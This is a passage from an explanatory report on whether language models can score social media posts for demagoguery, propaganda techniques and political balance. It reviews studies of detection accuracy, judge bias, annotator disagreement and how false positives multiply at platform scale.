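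The method of averaging also affects the score, which is why Milner and colleagues give two figures for one classifier. A macro F1 is the plain average of the scores for each technique, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one. A micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common techniques count for more. The classifier's macro score of 0.24 is far below its micro score of 0.42, which suggests it does much worse on rare techniques. Creanga and colleagues describe their headline score as a macro F1, but they calculated it from overall precision and recall. The plain average of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on the 14 techniques is only 0.52.

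### Which techniques models miss

Models are best at spotting charged words. In the test by Creanga and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.94 on loaded language and 0.82 on name-calling, but only 0.29 on false dilemmas and 0.18 on bandwagon appeals, which urge people to believe something because others do. The high scores overstate the model's ability, because a long news article is likely to contain some loaded language, and a program that always answered yes would often be right.

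The Slavic corpus shows the same pattern. Piskorski and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each language, and the scores reached 0.68 for name-calling in Bulgarian and 0.59 for loaded language in Polish. The score for false equivalence, which treats unlike things as alike, was zero in all three languages.

Part of the reason is a lack of examples. The corpus contains 1,110 cases of loaded language but only 74 of false equivalence, and some test sets had just three or four. But the prompted models, which needed no training examples, also did poorly on the distraction strategy, which includes whataboutism and straw men. Their F1 scores on this strategy ranged from 0.08 to 0.28.

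These techniques also depend on information outside the sentence. A reader has to know what the opponent really said to recognise a straw man, remember the original question to recognise whataboutism, and understand both things being compared to recognise a false equivalence. Piskorski and colleagues report that their human annotators found these techniques among the hardest to detect reliably.

This makes demagoguery harder to detect. If the activist deleted every charged word but kept the false dilemma, the post would be just as demagogic, and models are worst at recognising that kind of reasoning.

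Asking a model to explain its answers doesn't reliably help, because it can find reasons to flag techniques that aren't there. When Creanga and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to justify each technique it listed, it found 95 per cent of the techniques present instead of 71 per cent, but the share of its answers that were right fell from 54 to 37 per cent.

### How far people agree

A model can't consistently match human labels if the human annotators disagree with one another. Jose and colleagues quote agreement figures for the articles behind the SemEval benchmark, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. When annotators worked independently, agreement on both which phrase to mark and which technique it used was only 0.24 to 0.28. After they reconciled their labels with a third person's help, it rose to between 0.39 and 0.74.

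Over several rounds, Afroz and colleagues trained nine annotators with a range of political views. They then scored each annotator against the others, much as they scored the models, and the average F1 was 0.63. The best model reached 0.41 on the same kind of news. The real gap is probably wider, because the researchers chose ambiguous articles for the human comparison.

Kmainasi and colleagues also prompted two large commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to detect whether English sentences contained any technique. GPT-5 had a macro F1 of 0.66 and Gemini 0.67, while a coin toss would have scored 0.47. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from 2024, scored 0.68 with prompting alone and 0.74 after training on the annotators' labels. On Arabic texts, Gemini did no better than a coin toss.

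The more generally capable models therefore did not score higher, probably because they lacked information about what these annotators counted as propaganda. In this dataset, a single loaded phrase makes a sentence "propagandistic", and a capable model might reasonably label it differently. Stronger models are now available and may do better, but they will face the same problem unless the platform gives them a clear definition and examples.

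### Grading a whole speech

In *Populism Meets AI*, Jung, Chatterley and colleagues (2025) adapted the course that trains human coders for the Global Populism Database into a prompt for models. The prompt is about 65,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. It defines populism, contrasts it with pluralism and explains why a coder should judge a speech as a whole. It then lists six populist features to look for, such as presenting the elite as a conspiracy, and their pluralist opposites.

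The prompt then includes ten speeches that experts have already graded, with the reasons for each grade. A speech by Tony Blair is graded 0, one by Stephen Harper 1, one by Sarah Palin 1.5 and one by Evo Morales 2. These examples show what the grades mean. The prompt ends with instructions for combining the model's observations into one grade.

The researchers tested GPT-5 and several open-weight models (models anyone can download) from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. Each model graded 12 speeches five times. The speakers were David Cameron of the United Kingdom, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey and Milo Đukanović of Montenegro, with four speeches each.

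The main measure was the intraclass correlation, which is 1 only if the model and the human coders give every speech the same grade. With extended reasoning, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 0.958 and GPT-5 scored 0.951. Their grades differed from the human grade by an average of about 0.13 and 0.15 points, respectively. GPT-5 scored 0.90 with minimal reasoning, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored only 0.48.

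These results are much better than any in the table above, but they come from an easy set of speeches. The human coders graded nine of the 12 speeches 0.5 or less and the other three, all by Erdoğan, above 1.7. A judge who gave those three 1.9 and the rest 0 would have an intraclass correlation of 0.98, higher than either model's. The test therefore shows that the models can tell very populist speeches from those with little or no populism, but it gives little evidence of whether they can grade the cases in between.

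The one speech with a middling grade, by Đukanović, averaged 0.5 because one coder gave it 0 and the other gave it 1. GPT-5 gave it 0 all five times. The experts disagreed by half the scale, so we can't tell whether the model was wrong.

The models might also have recognised the speakers and graded their reputations, but one of Erdoğan's speeches counts against this. His speech to an international audience had a human grade of only 0.2, and GPT-5 gave it 0.18 on average, so GPT-5 was not simply marking him as a populist. The models may still have seen the published grades in training.

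The better models tended to avoid the ends of the scale. GPT-5 gave Erdoğan's campaign speech 1.7 on average, where the human grade was 2. This matters little for ranking, because a platform can stretch the scale as long as the order is right. Variation between runs could do more harm. GPT-5's grades for another Erdoğan speech ranged from 1.1 to 1.8.

### Why length helps

van der Veen, Dzebo and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying populist language in American presidential and governor speeches*, provide a larger test with a simpler method. They trained a small language model to label sentences as populist, pluralist or neutral, and then classified each speech by its share of populist sentences. The model labelled 66 per cent of sentences correctly for governors and 70 per cent for presidential candidates. For whole speeches, the figures were 84 per cent of 288 and 89 per cent of 45. The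 comparison exaggerates the gain, since a guess among three labels is right less often than a guess between two, but there is a good statistical reason to expect one.

Suppose a classifier catches 70 per cent of populist sentences and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. The share of a speech that it flags will be, on average:

Flagged share = 0.7 × populist share + 0.2 × (1 − populist share)

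Two speeches have 200 sentences each, with 60 populist sentences in the first and 10 in the second. The classifier flags about 70 sentences in the first and 45 in the second. If its mistakes are independent, chance will usually shift each count by only about 6, so the first speech will almost always have more flags. Yet 38 of the 45 flags in the second speech are wrong. The classifier ranks the speeches correctly but is unreliable on individual sentences, and a short post may be only one sentence long.

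In *PopBERT. Detecting populism and its host ideologies in the German Bundestag*, Erhard, Hanke and colleagues (2023) had five trained coders label 8,795 sentences from the German parliament. The coders' agreement was only moderate for attacks on the elite (0.41, where 0 is chance) and weaker for appeals to the people (0.24). But when the researchers averaged their classifier's scores by party, the averages correlated strongly with an independent survey of experts, at 0.90 for anti-elitism and 0.75 for appeals to the people. These correlations are rough because there are only a handful of parties. The researchers write that they did not intend the classifier to decide anything from a single prediction.

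Averaging a classifier's scores removes only the mistakes that vary from sentence to sentence. If the classifier labels every attack on a government as populist, opposition politicians will look more populist than ministers no matter how many sentences it scores.

A large language model that grades a speech in one go doesn't average sentences, but a longer text still gives it more evidence, such as whether a theme recurs and whether the speaker answers opponents fairly elsewhere. It also doesn't have to match an annotator's marking of where a phrase begins and ends. The success of Jung and colleagues may be due as much to their detailed prompt and stronger models as to the length of the speeches, because the studies of techniques mostly used short prompts and smaller models. None of these studies tested one large language model on both tasks with the same texts.

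Results on short posts are less encouraging. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models could classify short texts, averaging 72 words, as persuasive or not. Half the texts were persuasive, so always answering yes would give an F1 of 0.67. The models scored about 0.75 on posts by diplomats and officials on X, but between 0.62 and 0.67 on arguments from Reddit, a discussion site, which is no better than always answering yes. The models were GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and their prompts included nothing like a human coder's training course.

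A platform could make up for the shortness of single posts by grading together everything an account had posted in the past month. But this would produce a score for the author, which would lower the ranking of the activist's holiday photos along with his posts about newcomers.

### A post that quotes a demagogue

A neighbour of the activist posts: "'Anyone who defends them has picked a side. How soon do they go?' He wrote that about families who rent here legally. This is how people talk themselves into driving others from their homes. I defend them." The post quotes the activist's demagoguery word for word, but the neighbour is defending the people it targets.

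A detector that processes one sentence at a time, like the one built by Jose and colleagues, would assess the activist's sentences without the reply to them. It would probably mark the false dilemma and could give the neighbour's post the same score as the original. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes the general problem. Systems that don't distinguish using words as one's own from mentioning them to talk about them are more likely to flag counterspeech, meaning posts that challenge hateful or misleading ones. The paper also reports that teaching models the distinction helps.

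A language model that reads the whole post has the evidence it needs here, because the neighbour states her own view clearly. Other cases are harder. A second neighbour posts the same quotation and adds, "At last, someone says it." This post shares most of its words with the first, but it is demagogic. A third posts a screenshot of the quotation with the comment "Read this." He could be warning people or recruiting them, and a model could tell which only from his earlier posts or his audience's replies.

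Even if a model judges the first neighbour's post correctly, the platform has to decide what the score is for. The post should score well if the score is meant to describe what its author is doing. It is less clear how the post should score if the aim is to limit how many people read demagoguery, because the post shows the activist's words to more people.

### An angry accusation that is fair

After a fire in a block of council flats, a tenant writes: "The council was warned three times that the fire doors in Elm Court didn't close. It did nothing, and two of our neighbours are dead. These people are a disgrace. They must resign." Suppose a public inquiry has confirmed the three warnings.

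A technique detector would mark "disgrace" as loaded language and arguably as name-calling, and it could mark the mention of the dead as an appeal to emotion. A populism classifier might also flag the post, since it sets ordinary residents against people in power in moral terms. Erhard and colleagues' classifier flagged a much milder sentence on both counts: "For tenants, this government inaction is really costing them dearly."

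On Roberts-Miller's definition, though, the post isn't demagogic. It blames particular people for something they did, and evidence could clear them. Resignation is a normal way of holding officials to account. Readers can still argue about who was responsible and what should happen next.

Another post about the same fire reads: "Elm Court burned because the council is full of people like them. They have never cared whether we live or die. It's time they found out how it feels." This author blames a group for what it is, makes no claim that could be settled with evidence, and wants the group to suffer. The two posts are about equally angry, so a detector that responds to anger would treat them alike, which would be unfair to the tenant.

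If the inquiry had found no warnings, the tenant's accusation would be false but still not demagogic, so a platform would need to check the claim separately.

An LLM judge could follow written criteria that reflect these differences, such as whom the post blames and for what, whether evidence could change the verdict, what the author wants done, and whether the author endorses any words quoted. Current models seem capable of this, but the studies described here don't test it. A useful test would use matched pairs like the two posts about the fire, labelled by people from opposing political sides.

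### Persuasion written by AI

Modzelewski and colleagues also tested whether persuasion is harder to detect when an AI system writes it. They took persuasive texts written by people from news articles, X posts and Reddit discussions. Four language models then paraphrased each text, made its persuasion stronger, made it subtler, or wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary. The resulting benchmark, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 texts in six languages.

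How well detectors recognised machine-written persuasion depended on the instruction given to the writing model. In English, paraphrasing hardly changed the detectors' F1 scores. The scores rose by about 5 per cent on average when the model had made the persuasion stronger, and by about 10 per cent when it had written freely from a summary. When writing freely, the models seem to have overdone the persuasion, using many commands and a dense, varied vocabulary.

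When the instruction was to persuade subtly, the detectors' scores fell by about 20 per cent on average. On texts based on news articles, GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 0.74 to 0.40, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell only from 0.76 to 0.65. The non-persuasive texts stayed the same, so the scores fell because the detectors missed more of the persuasion. On the subtle English texts, every detector would have scored at least as well by flagging every text as persuasive. The same pattern appeared in the other five languages.

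The propaganda detector built by Jose and colleagues also did well on unsubtle material. They asked three models to write propaganda articles, and the detector flagged 99 per cent of those by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 and 77 per cent of those by Llama 3.1. It also flagged a quarter of the articles that Mistral wrote when told to avoid propaganda.

The subtle versions used "might" more often and relied more on plain statements. They may simply be less manipulative, in which case a lower score would be correct, though the human checks are some evidence against this. Two annotators reviewed 400 of the English AI-written texts, and in about 98 per cent of cases both agreed that the text was persuasive and followed its instruction. But Modzelewski and colleagues did not measure how the texts affected readers, so it is unclear how much persuasive force the subtle versions had lost.

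## Can a model judge balance without imposing a slant?

Suppose a nurse writes a post in favour of keeping a hospital open and never mentions the cost. To call the post unbalanced, a model must already count cost as a serious consideration, because nothing in the post indicates that it is. Unlike demagoguery, which leaves traces in the wording, a lack of balance consists of what the author left out. The model therefore has to rely on a view from outside the text about which positions deserve a hearing and how much space each should get.

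A post that gives both sides equal space can still mislead readers. If a laboratory finds lead in the tap water and one resident insists that it faked the result, giving each of them a paragraph makes a settled matter look open. Equal space is more reasonable in a dispute over a hospital, where both sides may accept the same figures and weigh them differently. Many political disputes fall between these cases, because people disagree about the facts and about which facts experts have settled.

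It is also doubtful that every post should be balanced. The nurse is an advocate, and readers can hear about the cost from someone else. A feed can represent both sides fairly even if each post argues for only one. A balance score makes more sense for posts that claim to report on a dispute than for posts that openly take a side.

### Choosing a reference point

Researchers have tried to measure balance without ruling on each dispute themselves. Most of this work concerns chatbots' answers, but its definitions of balance could also apply to posts.

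One approach is to test for symmetry by asking a model to argue for a policy, then against it, and comparing the two answers. The tester doesn't need to know which side is right. But a model that argued equally well for the laboratory and for the resident who calls it a fraud would also pass.

Another approach is to check whether a single answer includes arguments from both sides. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test that used political questions designed by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer. Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90 per cent of the time.

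A country's political parties can also serve as the reference point. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral, then compared it with the parties' positions. The models favoured no single party and mostly landed near the middle, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. The political middle in Sweden differs from that in the United States, so a global platform would need a different reference point for each country.

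The last option is to ask readers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. A platform could likewise call a post balanced if readers on both sides thought it was fair. That would measure whether people accept the post, which depends partly on what they already believe.

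### How developers test their own models

The most detailed symmetry test is *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers. To count as even-handed, they had to be similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.

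Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Anthropic regards these four scores as similar. GPT-5 scored 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick only 66. The comparison was not quite equal, because some models ran with their usual standing instructions and others ran without them.

Individual answers were often one-sided. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent. The models were even-handed in that they treated the two requests alike, which a grader could see only by comparing both answers. Posts in a feed don't come in matched pairs, so a platform can't apply this definition to them directly.

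Anthropic's grader, Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 92 per cent of the time, and with Opus 4.1 94 per cent of the time. Human graders doing a similar task agreed only 85 per cent of the time. Yet Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, under the same written criteria, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex, while Claude failed such pairs. The two graders differed most on Llama 4's answers.

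OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles, from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version that reasons before answering, graded the responses for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
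- covering one side more than another
- refusing to answer without good reason

The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Bias appeared mainly on emotionally charged questions, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

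OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in the political ones.

Newer Claude models score higher on Anthropic's test of even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives it 98.3 per cent, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. The gain came from requests to persuade the user and to write humorous stories with a political message. In October 2026, Anthropic reported 99 per cent for its 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on an AI-run news site. In the site's own, much smaller test, a judge from another company rated two of these models even-handed on 34 to 36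 of 36 prompt pairs. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated that same month, refers to the 2025 evaluation but gives no new scores.

### Why fair answers don't guarantee fair grades

An LLM judge has to score each post or pick the better of two, so it can't stay neutral as a chatbot can, by presenting both sides and declining to choose. Training a model not to express opinions in its answers doesn't necessarily remove whatever would bias these judgments.

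Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 people who used their own ChatGPT accounts to ask about the 2026 American midterm elections. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When it could draw on its memory of past conversations, its answers shifted towards the user's party, but only by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

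In the other test, the models were not allowed to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 per cent. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a fair point about chatbots, but a platform building an LLM judge would probably use the developer interface too.

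These percentages show how consistent the preference is, not how strong it is. A model that rated every Democrat 0.52 and every Republican 0.48 would choose the Democrat every time. The same could happen in ranking, where a slant of 0.04 would move each post slightly if the judge scored posts separately, but would decide every close comparison in favour of one side if the judge picked the better of two posts.

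Comparisons also introduce errors unrelated to politics. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A much stronger model, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7 per cent.

How slanted a model appears depends heavily on the test, as the results for GPT and Grok show. The tests used different versions of the models, so the table is better for comparing the tests than the models.

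| Test | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Equal help with opposite requests (Anthropic, 2025) | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| Arguments from both sides (Schaul, June 2026) | Almost always left-leaning only | More left-leaning arguments on average |
| Swedish parties' positions (Chalmers University of Technology, October 2026) | Mostly neutral | Deviated on migration, crime and gender |
| Forced choice of candidate (Bot Mutiny, October 2026) | Democrat in 97% | Republican in 92% |

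### What happens when models grade

The clearest evidence of consistent slant in grading comes from a study in which models rated political systems rather than ranking posts. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each answer 54 questions about each of 171 countries for the year 2023. The questions came from V-Dem, a project in which experts score countries on matters such as whether the media are biased against the opposition. V-Dem published its ratings after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

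GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.64 with the experts' ratings and Llama's had one of 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern. But GPT-4o was more pessimistic than the experts about roughly 80 per cent of countries, and Llama was more optimistic than them about 97 per cent. The average gap was 0.28 points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama, on scales that mostly have four or five steps.

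Both models matched the experts almost perfectly on countries where the experts agreed, such as Denmark and Switzerland, but less closely where they disagreed, such as Libya and Rwanda. The models were therefore least helpful for the countries that experts were least sure how to rate.

For ranking, this pattern is worse than a constant error, because taking 0.1 off every post's score would leave the order unchanged. A model that took 0.3 off only the posts about contested subjects would push political argument below recipes and holiday photos, and a model with the opposite bias would lift it above them. The platform might make that choice without knowing it, by picking one company's model over another's.

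Weidmann and colleagues class a rating task as hard if it requires much interpretation and if the rater has to supply the evidence. Labelling a post's stance requires interpretation, but the post contains the evidence. Judging its balance also requires knowing what the post omitted, so the rater has to supply some of the evidence, as in rating a democracy.

Tests of how models judge political texts give mixed results. *Poli-Bias* (2026) had LLM judges compare pairs of answers about international conflicts and look for signs that one country got better treatment. Hiding the countries' names hardly changed the scores, which is fairly reassuring. But a model judging a single post would not have a matching text to compare it with, as these judges did.

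*PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen for their different leanings: Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To check them, the researchers supplied three texts, one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one meant to be balanced. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, the average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. The judges told the texts apart easily, but all of them placed the balanced one somewhat to the left. Their close agreement doesn't show whether the text did lean left or the three models shared an error.

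LLM judges agreed less with people in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). The researchers sampled 100 responses from the part of their experiment where the judges agreed least with one another. On these, the judges' average rating of political slant correlated at 0.63 with the average human rating. The human raters were three volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory, so they are a narrow standard for comparison.

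None of these studies had a judge score the quality of left-wing and right-wing posts that were equally well argued. A feed would need that test, and a platform could build it by writing each argument twice, once for each side, with equally strong evidence.

### Slant inherited from the labels

Classifiers that detect toxic language are an older example of systematic bias. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Much of the bias came from the training labels, because raters had judged the dialect's ordinary expressions by the norms of other speakers. When raters were told a tweet's likely dialect, they labelled fewer tweets in African American English offensive.

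Unlike those classifiers, an LLM judge can follow an instruction to ignore dialect, but it may still be biased in a less visible way. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models, including GPT-4, the same content in African American English and in standard American English. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English, even though some described African Americans favourably when asked directly. Training on human feedback had softened the models' open statements about African Americans without removing the hidden bias against speakers of the dialect.

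These models are now old, and the study didn't ask them to rate posts. Still, a model judging balance could easily mistake a formal style for fairness. A platform could test for this by having fluent speakers rewrite posts in another dialect and checking whether the scores change.

### What a majority label hides

Human raters usually disagree about balance, and researchers often take the majority's view as ground truth. Suppose 100 people rate three posts about closing a hospital. Seventy of them want to keep it open and 30 want to close it. The first two posts are equally well argued.

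| Post | Keep-open raters who call it fair (of 70) | Close-it raters who call it fair (of 30) | Total | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for keeping it open | 56 | 3 | 59 | Fair |
| Argues for closing it | 7 | 24 | 31 | Unfair |
| Sets out both cases | 42 | 18 | 60 | Fair |

In each group, 80 per cent approve of the post on their own side and 10 per cent approve of the post on the other side. The two groups are equally partisan, but the posts get opposite labels because one group is larger. A classifier trained on these labels would downrank only the post arguing for closure.

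The labels also don't distinguish the first post from the third. Both are "fair", with 59 and 60 votes, but the first has almost no support from one of the two groups, while the third has 60 per cent approval in both.

Giving the groups equal weight brings both one-sided posts to 45 per cent, so the larger group no longer has an advantage. Scoring each post by its approval in the less favourable group separates the posts more sharply, with 10 per cent for each one-sided post and 60 per cent for the other. But that rule lets either group veto a post. If most people in one group believed that a laboratory had faked its tests, an accurate report of the results would score badly. The platform also has to decide which groups count, and people who divide over a hospital may not divide the same way over immigration.

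### Comparing scores with community votes

Checking a model's scores against readers' votes is cheaper than recruiting raters. Brooks and colleagues describe a project in which Alejandro Botas used language models to grade a quarter of the posts published since 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The models scored each post from 1 to 10 for "epistemic quality", roughly how well it helps readers understand the subject. Botas then compared the scores with karma, the forum's measure of readers' votes.

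The stronger GPT-5 models gave scores that correlated more closely with karma. Giving the same model more careful instructions also raised the correlation. Botas takes this as evidence that the scores track real quality to some extent, but acknowledges that the models could be picking up other things that readers reward, such as signs of who wrote the post.

Karma is a poor test of slant. The people who vote on a specialist forum share many assumptions, so a model with the same assumptions would match their votes better than one without them. On a large platform, the same method would favour whichever side voted more. Botas suggests a better test, which is to have philosophers grade the same posts with the same criteria.

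### Many slanted people or one slanted model

Human moderators and experts have political views too. Weidmann and colleagues did their study partly because political scientists were debating whether V-Dem's experts had let their own pessimism affect their ratings. To improve on people, a model only has to be less slanted than those who would otherwise do the work, but the studies above don't compare models with working moderators on the same posts.

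A single model can slant a ranking more than a group of moderators who make larger errors, because the moderators' biases can partly cancel out while the model applies the same bias everywhere. Suppose half of a platform's moderators take 0.1 off the score of every left-wing post, and the other half take 0.1 off every right-wing post. If the platform assigns posts at random, each post loses 0.05 on average, whichever side it comes from. Suppose instead that a model scores right-wing posts correctly but takes 0.06 off every left-wing post. If the two sides post equally often, the model's average error is smaller, at 0.03, but all of it falls on left-wing posts.

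Real moderators are less varied than this. A company may recruit them from the same places and train them on the same rules, so they can share biases. A model's slant is also easier to measure, since a platform can run thousands of mirrored posts through it overnight and repeat the test after every update. Correcting the slant is harder than measuring it. If the slant is larger on more contested subjects, as it was for the democracy ratings, adding a fixed amount to one side's scores won't remove it.

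Combining several models' ratings could help. When Weidmann and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's ratings with Llama's, the gap between the models' ratings and the experts' shrank to about 0.1 points and no longer grew on the disputed countries. Averaging worked because one model was too pessimistic and the other too optimistic, which the researchers knew only because they had expert ratings. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that a majority vote among LLM judges gained little when the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

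## How do small error rates add up across a large platform?

Most posts on a large platform are not demagogic. A classifier that wrongly flags only a few per cent of them can therefore make far more wrong flags than right ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that people publish 500 million posts a day and that 1 per cent of them (the base rate), or 5 million, are demagogic. A classifier with a recall of 90 per cent flags 4.5 million of these. If its false-positive rate is 5 per cent, it also wrongly flags 24.75 million of the other 495 million posts. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is then 4.5 / (4.5 + 24.75), or about 15 per cent.

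| False-positive rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 million | 24.75 million | 15% |
| 1% | 4.5 million | 4.95 million | 48% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 million | 0.5 million | 90% |

For nine in ten of its flags to be right, this classifier could wrongly flag only one innocent post in a thousand. Even that error rate would be too high for a rarer target. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures rule-breaking. They calculate that if 0.1 per cent of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of all flags wrong.

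Laboratory tests can hide this problem. If half the posts in a test were demagogic, the classifier in the first row would have a precision of 95 per cent. The tests of deceptive arguments and of short persuasive texts both used evenly split collections.

### A random day of tweets

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between test collections and real posts. They drew random samples for eight languages and four English-speaking countries from the roughly 375 million tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Three trained annotators labelled each of 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, only 0.7 per cent were hateful.

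The researchers then tested hate speech classifiers, including the Perspective API (a widely used toxicity detector) and two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. All date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers measured average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds. The classifiers averaged 40 per cent on the datasets academics normally use, but only 9.4 per cent on the random tweets. The best classifier did not reach 50 per cent on both precision and recall at the same time in any language or country.

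One reason is that the classifiers confused hateful tweets with merely offensive ones, which were between 2.5 and 19 times as common. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifiers rated most hateful were only offensive. A demagoguery classifier would have the same problem if angry but fair posts, such as the tenant's complaint about the fire doors, outnumber demagogic ones.

Human reviewers could correct the wrong flags, but to catch more than 80 per cent of the hate, they would have to read at least 10 per cent of all tweets, which in English alone meant 5.1 million a day. Platforms may do better with their private models and user data, which the researchers didn't have.

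### Why ranking can tolerate more mistakes than removal

Removal is all or nothing, so platforms reserve automatic removal for cases where the classifier is very confident. In the survey *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), Facebook researchers Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues explain that less certain cases go to human reviewers, and that the platform may demote a post while it waits for their decision.

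Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, so nearly one removal in ten is wrong. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), wrong removals were less than 0.1 per cent of everything posted. That rate allows for up to 100 million wrong removals per 100 billion posts, and users produce hundreds of billions of posts each quarter.

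Overall precision is also a poor measure of precision on difficult judgments. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that the company acts against hundreds of millions of Facebook posts for spam each quarter, but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Precision on violence and incitement could therefore be much lower without noticeably changing the overall figure.

A ranking system can scale the penalty for a flagged post to the probability that the post is demagogic. When precision is 15 per cent, that probability is 15 per cent, so the platform can apply 15 per cent of the full penalty. If the full penalty were 0.4 points, the post would lose 0.06. In the earlier example of three posts about rents, that equals the gap in engagement score between the joke and the explanation. A penalty this small can reorder posts with nearly equal scores, but it won't move a post that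 users strongly want to see far down the ranking.

Small penalties can do serious harm if they keep falling on the same people. If a classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent posts and its mistakes are independent, an author who writes 20 innocent posts has a 64 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag, but most of the posts are not flagged. If the mistakes instead depend on the author's dialect or usual subject, the same 5 per cent could mean that one author in 20 has every post flagged and loses readers every day.

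### Picking the best posts with a noisy score

A platform can also use a quality score to choose posts to promote. Suppose that the score and true quality have a correlation of 0.6 and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For posts selected by score, with both quantities measured in standard deviations from their means:

Average quality = correlation × average score

The top 1 per cent of a normal distribution averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.6 between score and quality, posts in the top 1 per cent by score therefore average 0.6 × 2.7, or about 1.6, standard deviations above the mean in quality. Posts chosen by a perfect score would average 2.7, so the noisy score achieves 60 per cent of the possible gain over random selection. Only about one selected post in 40 is below average in quality.

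It is much worse at finding the very best posts. Fewer than one in five of the selected posts belong in the top 1 per cent. A platform that wants a better feed on average could accept this, but one that gives an award or a large payment to the highest-scoring authors would mostly reward the wrong people.

A correlation of 0.6 is plausible for current models. GPT-4o's ratings of democracies, for instance, had a correlation of 0.64 with experts' ratings. But the calculation assumes that the model can tell good posts from excellent ones as reliably as bad from good. A model might reach 0.6 largely by recognising obvious rants, and be little help in choosing among posts that are all fairly good.

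### What it costs to read everything

A platform needs to score a post's content only once, however many people see it. The cost depends on the number of posts, the number of tokens per post and the price per token:

Daily cost = posts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

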